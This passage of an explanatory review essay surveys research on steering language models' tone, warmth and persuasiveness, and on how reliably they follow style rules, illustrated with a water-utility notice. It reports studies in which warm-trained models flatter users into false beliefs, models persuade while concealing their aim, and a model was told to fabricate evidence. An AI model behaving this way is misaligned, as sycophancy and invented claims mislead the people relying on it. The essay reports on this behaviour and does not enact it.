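which equals 1 when the two point in exactly the same direction. Another check uses a model trained to decide whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The contradiction rate is the share of rewrites that this model classifies as contradicting their originals.

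In *Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control*, Inoshita (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite 800 news texts, each as one neutral sentence and again with a sentence of background added. An emotion classifier's combined score for anger, fear and surprise fell by 13.1% in the single-sentence versions and 19.3% in those with background. Average similarity to the originals was 0.85 for the single-sentence versions and 0.83 with background, and the contradiction rates were 1.9% and 3.6%. The single-sentence versions were noticeably harder to read.

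Inoshita found almost no correlation between how much calmer a rewrite was and how similar it stayed to the original, and concluded that tone and meaning can be controlled independently. The checks are too coarse to support that conclusion. The inference model tested whether the rewrite followed from the original, and a rewrite can pass that test while leaving things out. "Households must cut their use" follows from "Households must cut their use by a fifth" but omits the target. Embedding similarity can also miss a reversed claim, like the one in Claude Haiku's grammar edit. *Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026) cites work by Baris Schlicht and colleagues (2024) in which chatbots frequently introduced factual errors and altered the meaning when removing bias from news.

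The results by subject also count against full independence. The emotion score fell by about a fifth in the one-sentence versions of sports, business and technology news, but did not fall in world news. Inoshita attributes this to words such as "explosion" and "attack", which are part of the facts in world news. A calm rewrite without them would leave out what happened.

A text can remain slanted even when its facts are preserved. In *Recognizing Is Not Reversing*, Liu (2026) had a model slant 60 news articles through known changes to evaluative words, the prominence of the people involved, or the order of information. This produced 540 versions without altering the facts. Three other models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6, then tried to identify the slant and write a faithful version with as little framing as possible.

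The models' rewrites scored about 0.84 out of 1 for preserving facts but undid only 4.4% to 6.8% of the planted changes. Even when a model had correctly identified the type and direction of the slant, it undid only 7.1%. Changes in the order of information were the hardest to undo. Kimi was the best at recognising slant, but it also reported a problem in three quarters of the untouched articles.

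Some of this failure may come from the test. The models never saw the original articles, and a writer can make a slanted passage fairer without restoring the original choice of subject or order, so a low reversal score does not prove that the rewrite was still biased. Low scores still suggest that "make this neutral" mostly leaves an article's structure in place. A user who objects to the order or emphasis should therefore ask for those changes specifically.

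### Does warmth cost accuracy?

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether making a model warmer changes only the manner of its replies. They fine-tuned five models on chatbot replies that GPT-4o had rewritten in a warmer style. Their preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reproduces the rewriting prompt, which told GPT-4o to preserve all factual details while using caring language and validating the user's feelings.

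The warm models made more mistakes on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories, by an average of 7.4 percentage points (the abstract gives 10 to 30). The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. In the paper's illustration, a user who is feeling down suggests that the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees.

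Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the style of the examples, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold versions of the same replies. The models trained on cold replies were about as accurate as the original models, or more accurate. This is good evidence that something about the warm replies caused the errors, though the two styles may differ in more than warmth.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues disputed that explanation in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (October 2026). They fine-tuned three models on a larger set of similar conversations, once with the original chatbot replies and once with warm rewrites. The table gives the change in accuracy from before fine-tuning, in percentage points.

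| Test | Training replies | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | original | −2 | −5 | −14 |
| | warm | −6 | −9 | −5 |
| Common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | original | −9 | −9 | −3 |
| | warm | −9 | −6 | −2 |
| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | original | −2 | −3 | −10 |
| | warm | −3 | −4 | −9 |

Training on the original replies did about as much harm as training on the warm ones, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the mismatch between long conversations in training and short factual questions in the tests. But that mismatch would also have affected the cold models, which did not get worse. The original replies may differ from the rewrites in quality as well as tone, so the new control isn't perfect either.

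In a second experiment, the same team trained the models on tasks closer to the tests, either with warm replies throughout or with a tone suited to each task, such as firm replies to wrong opinions. Most scores then changed little, but warm training still lowered all three models' scores by 9 to 23 points on a test of whether models contradict their own stated beliefs under pressure. The models trained to vary their tone did better in every case.

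Most people ask for warmth in a prompt rather than train a model to be warm, and the evidence on warm prompts is less consistent. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm system prompts caused smaller and more variable losses in accuracy than training did, though accuracy fell by up to 14 points when the user had stated a wrong belief. Shi and colleagues found that a warm prompt reduced GPT-4o-mini's score on general knowledge from 73% to 62%. The same prompt halved Llama's score in medical reasoning but raised its score in mathematics from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the prompt's detailed instructions also encouraged reasoning. A prompt that asked for warmth about feelings and directness about facts avoided most of GPT-4o-mini's losses. None of these models is close to the best models of late 2026, so the size of the effect in those models is unknown.

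### How far can tone change on its own?

Tone can vary widely when the prompt fixes the conclusion. In one test in *FIGS*, a model called Luna answered 50 prompts in five styles, ranging from warm to cold and including blunt imperatives, with instructions to reach the correct conclusion each time. A judge model failed between 0% and 10% of the replies in each style. When Luna was instead told to agree with the user whatever the evidence, the judge failed 41 of the 50 replies. For the five styles, however, the prompts gave Luna the correct conclusion, which a user who asks for a warm answer usually doesn't have.

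A prompt for rewriting an existing text can specify which content must stay. The rewriting prompts in *MANTIS* (2026), a project on fake news detection, instruct a model to change only the emotional expression of a post and keep the certainty of its facts unchanged. This rules out the shift from "will" to "might" that often comes with softer language. The accompanying check is looser. A judge model assesses only whether the two versions present the same factual information and core claim, so a small change in certainty could easily pass.

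The same prompt instructs the model to delete or replace moral judgements. That makes sense for a news report, but the purpose of normative text is to make such judgements. Removing the judgement from "Wasting water in a drought is wrong", for example, would leave no claim. For such texts, "calm" is a safer instruction than "neutral", because a calm writer can still say what people ought to do.

The water company could ask the model to use calm wording but keep the figures, the degree of certainty and the strength of the advice unchanged. The model could then change "Households should stop squandering water before the taps run dry" to "Households should use less water, because supplies may fail in August", provided the company has forecast this. The new version removes the insult in "squandering" but keeps the risk to the supply, which readers need to know about even if it alarms them.

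## Do these instructions change how far readers are persuaded?

Readers may respond in the same way to "Households should stop squandering water before the taps run dry" and to a calmer rewrite, even though the two sound quite different. To test this, researchers need a randomised experiment, in which chance decides who reads which version, so that the groups are alike on average beforehand. If their opinions later differ by more than chance would explain, the difference comes from what they read.

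The largest experiments on how prompts affect persuasion were published in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025; "the Levers study" below). The three studies included 76,977 UK adults and 19 models. In each conversation, a model argued for one of 707 political positions, such as that the UK should let police use live facial recognition in public spaces. These positions are normative claims, so the Levers study measures how far models can change people's views about what ought to happen.

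Before and after the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 whether they supported the position, whether it was a bad idea and whether it would have good consequences. A control group talked to a model about harmless subjects such as cats or office work. The persuasive effect is the difference, in points, between the two groups' average final ratings.

### Eight ways to ask for persuasion

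All the persuading models had the same basic task of winning support for the position without revealing that goal. Each prompt added one of eight strategies, chosen at random. The table compares each strategy's effect with that of the basic prompt, averaged over all three studies, and gives the number of fact-checkable claims per conversation in the third study.

| Strategy | Instruction in brief | Difference from basic prompt (points) | Claims per conversation |
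|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Lead with new facts, studies and expert opinion | +2.29 | 21.8 |
| Mixture | Use whichever of the other strategies seem strongest | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Combine many kinds of argument and rebut objections | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Norms | Show that other people, especially similar ones, agree | +0.04 | 12.0 |
| Storytelling | Tell a moving story about a particular person | −0.02 | 6.9 |
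| None (basic prompt) | Be as persuasive as you can | 0 | 4.3 |
| Moral reframing | Connect the position to the user's own moral values | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Ask and listen first, then offer evidence | −1.53 | 2.4 |

Each difference has a standard error of about 0.23 points, so the norms and storytelling prompts were indistinguishable from the basic one. The other five differences are too large to explain by chance.

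Models given the basic prompt moved opinions by 8.3 points, and those given the information prompt moved them by 10.6, which is 27% more. Most of the effect therefore came without any advice on strategy. The choice of model could matter more than the choice of prompt. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in OpenAI's later training were 3.5 points apart.

To test whether the models followed their assigned strategies, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o grade 1,000 conversations for use of every strategy. In each group, the assigned strategy scored highest on average. No human checked these grades, and the team advises readers to interpret them cautiously.

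Moral reframing and deep canvassing did poorly with these prompts and models, but people might use them more successfully. The deep canvassing prompt told the model to hold back its evidence until it understood the user's main view. Conversations lasted about seven turns on average, so the model had little time left to argue. The team also suggests that people may find a machine's empathy less convincing.

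The studies also tested single messages, such as a water notice. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points and one by GPT-4.5 by 6.9, while conversations with the same models moved them 2.9 and 3.6 points more. The team did not vary the eight strategies in the single messages, so the ranking in the table may not hold for leaflets.

When the team followed up with participants in the first study a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

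### More facts, fewer of them true

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of the difference between prompts to information density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. Across the prompts, density and persuasion had a correlation of 0.77, though this estimate is imprecise (95% interval 0.09 to 0.99). Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. Participants' own ratings of how much they had learned showed a similar pattern, which makes it less likely that the result comes from how the team counted claims.

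The norms prompt doesn't fit this account well. In the third study it produced about as many claims as the debate prompt, yet it persuaded people slightly less than the basic prompt, which produced about a third as many. This may be because a claim about how many people support a policy gives the reader no reason to think the policy would work. The information prompt added 17.5 claims per conversation in that study, which at 0.30 points each predicts a gain of 5.2 points, but the actual gain was only 2.8. The number of claims is probably a rough proxy for something closer to the amount of relevant evidence.

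The extra claims were also less accurate. The next table compares the information prompt with the other seven prompts combined, for each model in the third study.

| Model | Claims per conversation | Share rated accurate | Effect on opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 3 → 11 | 90% → 84% | 8.5 → 10.4 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 9 → 28 | 78% → 62% | 11.8 → 15.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8 → 22 | 82% → 72% | 10.5 → 15.5 |
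| Grok-3 | 13 → 35 | 73% → 45% | 9.0 → 11.8 |

A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100, and the team counted claims rated above 50 as accurate. On a sample of messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

The false claims may have helped to persuade people, or they may have been a by-product of making so many claims. To test this, the team told a Llama model to make up evidence whenever that would be more persuasive than the truth. Persuasion did not increase, and the estimated effect was slightly negative (−0.7 points, not statistically significant). Conditions with more false claims were also no more persuasive once the total number of claims was taken into account. Both results favour the by-product explanation. But the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points,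 so it was a weak test of whether lying works.

A company that wants an informative notice can reduce this risk by supplying the figures itself. The information prompt called for specific studies and expert opinions but included none, so the models had to recall or invent them.

### The same prompt on newer models

The information prompt's advantage did not hold for every later model. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two experiments with 19,145 participants, comparing exactly the same information prompt with a plain prompt that asked the model to persuade but gave no advice on how. The issues were whether the US should raise its minimum wage to $15 and whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge residents.

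The table shows how much each model increased the share of participants who took its side, in percentage points.

| Experiment | Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| | Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| | Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
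| | GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| | Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Most of these differences are small compared with their margins of error, especially in November. The clearest exceptions are the two OpenAI models, which were less persuasive with the information prompt. GPT-5 went from the most persuasive model with the plain prompt to the least persuasive with the information prompt.

Part of the disagreement with the Levers study may come from how the two teams measured opinion. Chen and colleagues asked for agreement on a five-point scale and reduced the answers to support or no support, so someone who moved from strong disagreement to neutrality counted as unmoved. On the full scale, the information prompt was slightly ahead in August on both the minimum wage (0.55 against 0.49 scale points) and college fees (0.58 against 0.56). GPT-4.1 still did worse with that prompt on both issues, so the measure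 can't explain all of the disagreement.

OpenAI's models do not have a consistent weakness here either, since GPT-4.5 had gained more from the same prompt than any other model in the Levers study's third experiment. A prompt that makes one model more persuasive may make its successor less persuasive, so anyone who relies on such a prompt would need to retest it whenever the model changes.

### Why calls to action may get too much credit

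To find out why some conversations persuaded more than others, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 mini read samples of them and propose strategies that might explain the differences. They settled on ten, and GPT-5.2 rated 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 on each. The team then checked how the ratings related to changes in opinion.

Calls to action, such as suggesting that the participant sign a petition or phone a representative, had the strongest association with opinion change. For each additional point on the calls-to-action rating, opinions moved 0.38 points further towards the model's side on the five-point scale. Sources and numbers had almost no association (0.01), while rebutting the participant (−0.33) and hedging (−0.12) had negative associations. GPT-5 with the plain prompt used calls to action unusually often, which the team suggests as a possible reason for its success.

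Only the model and prompt were randomly assigned to each participant. The model's strategies arose during the conversation and depended partly on what the participant wrote, so the results don't establish that a persuasive prompt should ask for calls to action and forbid rebuttals.

Suppose a water company's chatbot talks to 100 households. Fifty are sympathetic and end up one point more favourable to saving water, whatever the chatbot writes. The other fifty don't move. The chatbot suggests fitting a rain barrel only to the sympathetic fifty, because they already seem to agree. The households that received this call to action will have moved by one point and the rest by zero, so it will look effective even though it changed nobody's mind. Similarly, rebuttals can look harmful because a model has more to rebut when the participant is resisting.

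When Chen and colleagues compared conversations that used the same model and prompt, the associations hardly changed, so differences between models probably don't explain them. Differences between participants still may, as in the rain barrel example. Signs of agreement in the conversations may also have influenced GPT-5.2's ratings. The team describes the results as associations and says that strategies would have to be assigned at random to establish causes.

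The Levers study assigned strategies at random, so its evidence on information prompts is stronger than the near-zero association for sources and numbers. That association can't cancel the randomised results, in either direction. However, random assignment doesn't establish which part of the information prompt caused the effect.

### Do confident words persuade?

Another experiment, reported in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), looked more closely at wording. People took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers to each question, either alone or while chatting with a persuader, who was another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned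 money when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for.

Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time when Claude was the persuader and 59.9% when a person was. The gap was larger when the persuader argued for the wrong answer (45.7% for Claude and 35.4% for a person) than for the right one (88.6% and 85.1%).

Claude's messages differed from the human ones in many ways. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, and people wrote 14. It also hedged less and used more maximisers, words such as "completely" and "totally" that mark the extreme end of a scale. To estimate how much these differences contributed, the team used mediation analysis, which splits a treatment's effect into the part that passes through a measured feature (the mediator) and the part that does not.

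Let $T$ be 1 for quiz takers who talked to Claude and 0 for those who talked to a person. Let $M$ be the density of maximisers in the persuader's messages and $Y$ the percentage of questions on which the quiz taker complied. The simplest version of the analysis fits two equations:

$$M = i_1 + aT + e_1, \qquad Y = i_2 + c'T + bM + e_2.$$

Here $a$ is how much Claude increases the use of maximisers, and $b$ is how much compliance rises with each unit of maximiser density among people with the same kind of persuader. The product $ab$ is the indirect effect, $c'$ is the direct effect, and their sum is the total effect. The $i$ terms are baselines, and the $e$ terms cover everything else. Liu and colleagues estimated $a$ at 0.15 and $b$ at 10.4, which gives an indirect effect of about 1.5 percentage points, or roughly a fifth of Claude's advantage.

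The calculation is simple, but reading $ab$ as a causal effect takes strong assumptions:

- Nothing unmeasured may influence both the mediator and the outcome. A persuader might write "definitely" more often when arguing for the right answer, for example, and people are also more likely to accept a right answer.
- The treatment may not change some other feature that affects both. If Claude knows more than the human persuaders, it may both sound more certain and give better reasons.
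- The outcome may not affect the mediator. A persuader who meets resistance may start to write differently.
- In this simple version, a maximiser must have the same effect whoever writes it.

Participants were randomly assigned to talk to Claude, which supports a causal reading of $a$ but not of $b$, because the number of maximisers was not assigned. Liu and colleagues warn that maximisers may be a proxy for other features of the text, and that their word counts ignored context.

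When the team put five features into one model, only maximisers had a statistically significant indirect effect, of 1.4 points. The estimate for length was over three times larger, at 4.8 points, but it was too imprecise to be significant, with an interval from −1.4 to 10.9. The results are therefore compatible with length explaining most of Claude's advantage or none of it.

The other measures of confidence give the maximiser result little support. Neither Claude's lower rate of hedging nor the use of boosters (weaker intensifiers such as "deeply") predicted compliance. In a follow-up study, DeepSeek v3 used maximisers even more than Claude, but its overall compliance rate was not significantly higher than that of the human persuaders in the first study. On this evidence, a water company would have no good reason to remove an honest "may" from its notice.

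Claude's advantage also shrank with use, from about 13 points on the first question by about one point per question, mainly because people became harder to mislead. After a quiz taker had remained at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, compliance on later questions was 60.5%, compared with 72.6% before. Compliance hardly changed after the same experience with a human persuader. For a company that expects to send its customers many notices, this decline matters more than the effect of the first notice.

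### Separating tone from length and content

None of these experiments measures the effect of tone alone. The information prompt in the Levers study produced about five times as many claims as the basic prompt, but it also included instructions to write authoritatively, use analogies, correct misconceptions and prefer logic to emotional appeals. Any of these could have contributed to the extra 2.3 points. In the quiz experiment, the two kinds of persuader differed in message length, vocabulary and probably knowledge, and nobody instructed Claude to sound more or less certain.

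A company that only wants to choose between two prompts can use the one that it finds produces more effective notices, without knowing why it works. But a claim such as "urgent language persuades people" depends on knowing why. A model told to be urgent may also write a longer notice, add a forecast about the reservoir and leave out its qualifications, so readers could be responding to the forecast rather than the urgent language. A prompt can also change the style conspicuously and opinions hardly at all, as the explicit instructions to manipulate often did in the Google DeepMind experiments.

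Correcting for length and content afterwards in a regression brings back the problem with $b$, because the model set both while writing. It is better to match the versions on both before anyone reads them. An experimenter could start with a list of facts and one recommendation, then have a model write a calm version and an urgent version with the same facts in the same order and nearly the same length. Separate raters who don't know the study's purpose would check that the versions differ only in urgency, because models often change the certainty of a claim when they change its tone.

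A further improvement is to vary the facts separately, so that readers get one of four notices: calm or urgent, with few facts or many. If $\bar{Y}$ is the average final opinion in each group, the effect of urgency is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\bar{Y}_{\text{urgent, few}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{calm, few}}) + (\bar{Y}_{\text{urgent, many}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{calm, many}})\right].$$

Each bracketed difference compares notices with the same facts. If the two differences are unequal, urgency works better with one amount of evidence than with the other. The experimenter should also write several sets of four notices on different subjects, because the effect of one unlucky phrase in a single notice could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of tone.

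Such an experiment would have to be large. In the third part of the Levers study, a comparison of two prompts with about 2,200 people each had a standard error of 0.47 points. If opinions varied as much as they did there, an experimenter would need about 3,800 readers per tone to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of one point. Tone alone may well have a smaller effect than that, since whole strategies differed from the basic prompt by only one or two points.

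Even this design can't completely separate tone from content. "Supplies will fail in August" sounds more urgent than "supplies may fail in August", but it also makes a different claim. The experimenter therefore has to decide whether certainty counts as tone or content and, if it counts as content, hold it constant. For a water notice, the experimenter should also measure water use as well as opinions, for example by comparing a water company's meter readings, because people can agree that households should use less water and still use as much as before.

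## How reliably do models obey rules about tone and sentence type?

An experiment that compares calm notices with urgent ones works only if the model writes calmly when the prompt tells it to. The compliance rate is the share of outputs that satisfy a rule. For a single rule about tone, published rates are close to 100%, but they depend heavily on who grades the text and how strictly. Rates are lower when a prompt asks for a particular degree of a quality, when it contains many rules, and when a user asks for the opposite of what the rule says.

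### One rule at a time

Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, built 4,000 prompts for business writing, such as marketing emails and internal memos about a smartphone or a savings account. Each prompt contained one to 20 rules from a list of 21. One rule on the list set the tone as "empathetic and apologetic", "formal and authoritative", "enthusiastic and inspiring" or "neutral and objective". Seven models, none newer than 2025, followed the tone rule in 99.2% to 99.95% of the responses to which it applied.

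Models followed some format rules much less often. When a prompt required lists made with dashes, Llama 3.3 70B complied 99% of the time and a small DeepSeek model 7%. Sounding empathetic is probably not that much easier for models than typing a dash, so the grading deserves a closer look.

Ordinary code checked the dashes, but a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the tone. It scored each text from 0 to 10 on whether the text kept the required tone throughout. Its instructions defined 5 as "neutral", 8 as "somewhat agree" and 10 as "completely agree". The team counted any score of 5 or more as a pass, including a neutral score.

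Results for another rule in the same list also suggest that the pass mark was lenient. The rule required "positive and empowering language" without words such as "problem" or "risk", and every model followed it more than 99.5% of the time. If the team drew its rules evenly, about 63% of the prompts with a tone rule also contained this one, and about a quarter of those with both rules required a "neutral and objective" tone. Since failures on either rule were rare, more than nine in ten of the texts written for that quarter must have passed both. An advertisement for a credit card can hardly be neutral and empowering at once, so the judge probably accepted a weak version of one or the other.

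The judge was not lenient about everything, since it passed only 66% to 79% of responses on a rule against unsupported superlatives. It also agreed fairly well with two human experts on 250 responses (0.82 and 0.83, against 0.94 between the experts), but that sample covered all the rules the judge graded, so the agreement is little evidence of how well it grades tone. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) summarises work by Harada and colleagues that found a larger discrepancy. With ten rules per prompt, a judge model found that 65.7% of responses kept all of them, while code found 21.3%. Code can check those rules, but it can't settle whether a text is empathetic, so nobody knows how much a judge inflates the figures for tone. The 99% is best read as the share of texts that were not plainly in the wrong tone.

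Sentence type is easier to check than tone. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 41 pairs of opposite rules, including imperative or declarative sentences, questions or statements, and formal or casual tone. When a prompt contained only one rule of a pair, every model followed it at least 94% of the time on average.

Code graded all of these responses using simplified measures. To distinguish imperative from declarative text, it calculates the share of sentences that are imperative and treats a low share as declarative, so a text made entirely of questions would pass as declarative. For formal tone, it mainly checks whether the model wrote "do not" or "don't", so a rude response can pass as formal.

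### Rules that developers set for themselves

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models against three sets of rules that AI companies wrote for their own models: OpenAI's Model Spec of April 2025, the constitution Anthropic published in 2023, and the rules for Sparrow, an early Google DeepMind chatbot. GPT-4.1 wrote 20 test prompts for each rule, and judge models decided whether the replies complied. When each company's model graded itself on that company's rules, the compliance rate was 81.6% for Anthropic, 75.9% for OpenAI and 64% for Google.

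The team searched for prompts that would test each rule and then chose a set meant to draw out both good and bad replies, so these figures don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. The three documents also contain different requirements, so the ranking is weak evidence of which company's models behave best. Self-grading seems to have mattered less, because the scores were similar when the team averaged the verdicts of judges from all three companies.

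To prevent condescension, one of OpenAI's rules asked models to refuse in about one sentence and "never be preachy". OpenAI's GPT models did well on it and most others did badly. The Claude models did better than the GPT models on the document as a whole but poorly on this rule, because their refusals were often long and contained remarks that a reader could find judgmental. However, the rule covers both length and tone, so a long but courteous refusal would also fail, and Anthropic had never promised to follow it.

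Another rule, for emergencies, told the model not to be "judgemental about the situation or prescriptive about the solution", and to give a disclaimer and some generic advice. Most models scored badly. Ahmed and colleagues read the judges' explanations and found that the judges had failed replies for explaining how to perform CPR. Somebody whose father has just collapsed needs firm instructions, so the fault was in the rule rather than the models. A low compliance rate can therefore mean that a rule about tone is badly written.

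These scores are for older models, tested against rules that have since changed. Anthropic replaced its constitution in early 2026, and OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 and retired much of its detailed guidance on style.

### Asking for a degree of something

Prompt writers often want a text to have a quality to a certain degree, such as a notice that is fairly persuasive but very formal. A pass or fail grade can't show whether a model can match that degree. Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, asked three models with 11 to 14 billion parameters to write the same text at five levels of a quality, from 0 (absent) to 4 (as strong as possible). The qualities were humour, persuasiveness, clarity, politeness, assertiveness and formality.

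To find out how strong each text seemed to a reader, the team had GPT-4.1 compare the five texts two at a time and pick the one with more of the quality. It saw each pair in both orders, in case it favoured whichever text came first. Adding up the results gives a ranking of the five texts, which the team compared with the requested order using Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_i$ is the difference between the requested and perceived rank of text $i$, and there are $n$ texts without ties, the correlation is

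$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i} d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

which for five texts is $1 - \sum d_i^2/20$. Suppose the water company requests five notices of increasing persuasiveness and the judge puts the third and fourth in the wrong order. Two of the differences are then 1 and the rest are 0, so the correlation is 0.9. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings average 0.

The team then added a second quality to the prompt, requested at a random level in each text. The table gives the average correlations for arguments with one quality and with two.

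| Quality ranked | Second quality | Llama 3.2 11B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness | Humour | 0.81 → 0.52 | 0.98 → 0.76 | 0.96 → 0.81 |
| Humour | Persuasiveness | 0.76 → 0.54 | 0.95 → 0.83 | 0.92 → 0.88 |
| Formality | Assertiveness | 0.92 → 0.41 | 0.98 → 0.92 | 0.99 → 0.94 |
| Assertiveness | Formality | 0.75 → 0.45 | 0.99 → 0.85 | 0.98 → 0.93 |
| Politeness | Clarity | 0.76 → 0.77 | 0.95 → 0.80 | 0.93 → 0.84 |
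| Clarity | Politeness | −0.02 → −0.05 | 0.52 → 0.12 | 0.65 → 0.63 |

When controlling only one quality, Gemma and Qwen did very well on everything except clarity. They may have struggled with clarity because a low level of it requires writing badly on purpose, which models have learned not to do. Adding a second quality usually made the ranking worse, and Llama's worsened by far the most.

Most of the drop in the correlations for persuasiveness remained in another version of the test, which kept the requested humour the same across all five texts. The correlations were then 0.58, 0.83 and 0.84. A judge may find an argument full of jokes less persuasive however well the model followed the request, but differences in jokes should have mattered much less in this version, so they probably do not explain most of the drop. Still, "Not Both" is too strong a title for Qwen's results, because a correlation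 above 0.8 means that its texts were nearly always in roughly the right order.

These correlations measure whether texts are in the right order, not how far apart they are. A model that wrote five almost identical notices, each slightly more persuasive than the last, would score a perfect 1. A company that asks for persuasiveness "2 out of 4" can expect a less persuasive text than the same model would write at "3 out of 4", but the text isn't guaranteed to be moderate by anyone else's standard. The company would do better to compare texts written at several levels and choose one.

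### Why long lists of rules fail

The risk of a breach builds up over a list of rules just as it does over the sentences of a notice. If a model keeps each of ten rules 95% of the time and failures are independent, the probability that all ten hold is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60,$$

so about four outputs in ten contain a breach. We can also work out the range without assuming independence. If a model keeps each of $n$ rules with probability $q$, then

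$$\max\bigl(0,\; 1 - n(1-q)\bigr) \;\le\; P(\text{all } n \text{ hold}) \;\le\; q.$$

If a model obeys each of ten rules in 95% of its outputs, it obeys all ten in 50% to 95% of them. The figure is 50% if no output breaks more than one rule, and 95% if every output that breaks one rule breaks all ten.

In the water notice, a model that broke one rule would often break others too. For example, "Stop wasting water now!" breaks "declarative sentences only", "no commands" and "calm" together. The model should therefore follow all the rules in the company's prompt somewhat more often than it would if the rules were independent.

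In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models between one and 12 rules from a pool of 36 and used code to check each rule, a test she called Constraint Saturation Evaluation. With eight rules, the models followed each rule about 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time. Within each model, failures on different rules were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.067. The strongest correlations were between rules that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, a response with the wrong number of sentences breaks every rule that involves counting sentences.

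Multiplying the 41% average across eight rules gives $0.41^8$, or less than 0.1%, which is far below 5.7%. The gap is probably mainly due to 41% being an average over strong and weak models and over easy and hard sets of rules. Suppose one model keeps each rule 80% of the time and another keeps none. Their average is 40%, but the first model keeps all eight rules in 17% of its responses, so the two together average 8%. An average compliance rate can safely be multiplied this way only if it comes from one model and similar prompts.

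In Vasileva's test of 15 models, the models followed a single rule only 71% of the time. The best model, GPT-5.5, followed every rule in fewer than half of its responses once there were seven rules, and twelve of the 15 fell below half at three rules or fewer. But many of the rules were puzzles that a water company would not set, such as avoiding a common letter or hiding a message in the text.

Adding rules also made each rule less likely to hold. On average, the rate per rule with $k$ rules in the prompt was close to

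$$72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1}.$$

The calculation with 95% is therefore too optimistic. Claude 4.7 Opus had the slowest decline of any model, with each added rule multiplying the rate at which it followed a given rule by 0.977. At that rate, a rule followed 95% of the time by itself would be followed about 77% of the time as one of ten, and only about 7% of outputs would follow all ten.

Compliance with rules about tone and sentence type may not decline so quickly. In Vasileva's results, compliance fell most for rules that a model has to keep track of while writing. Models always produced the right number of sentences when that was the only rule, but across all prompts with that rule they did so only 54% of the time. Compliance with a ban on one particular word fell only from 98% to 90%. "No questions" seems closer to the banned word, because a model can follow it by making the same simple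 choice in every sentence. Compliance with the tone rule tested by Purpura and colleagues also held up in prompts that contained more than ten other rules on average, although a lenient judge would miss a modest decline.

### From ten rules to 160

Developers of commercial products may put dozens of rules in a system prompt. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write a short essay while following 10 to 160 rules at once. Five rules were always present. They set the word count, the first word, the closing sentence and the number of paragraphs, and banned exclamation marks. The rest required or forbade particular words. The table shows the share of essays that followed every rule, as checked by code.

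| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 9% | 1% |

With 120 rules, no model wrote a single perfect essay.

Sonnet 5's share of perfect essays fell more steeply than the number of rules alone would explain. If it had kept every added rule as reliably as the first ten, and failures were independent, it would have written perfect essays 88% of the time with 20 rules, 77% with 40 and 60% with 80. The actual figures are far lower, even though the added rules were the simpler kind. These rules may have interfered with each other, because a short essay with a fixed length has limited room for required words.

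Sonnet 5 followed 20 of Eliav's rules better than GPT-5.5 followed seven of Vasileva's, so the number of rules is a poor measure of difficulty. Kutomanov criticizes the whole field for the same problem and proposes a standard unit, a rule that replaces one word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini can follow about 37 such rules at once while applying each correctly 95% of the time. The unit makes models easier to compare, but nobody has yet worked out how many of these replacements are as difficult as a tone rule such as "stay calm".

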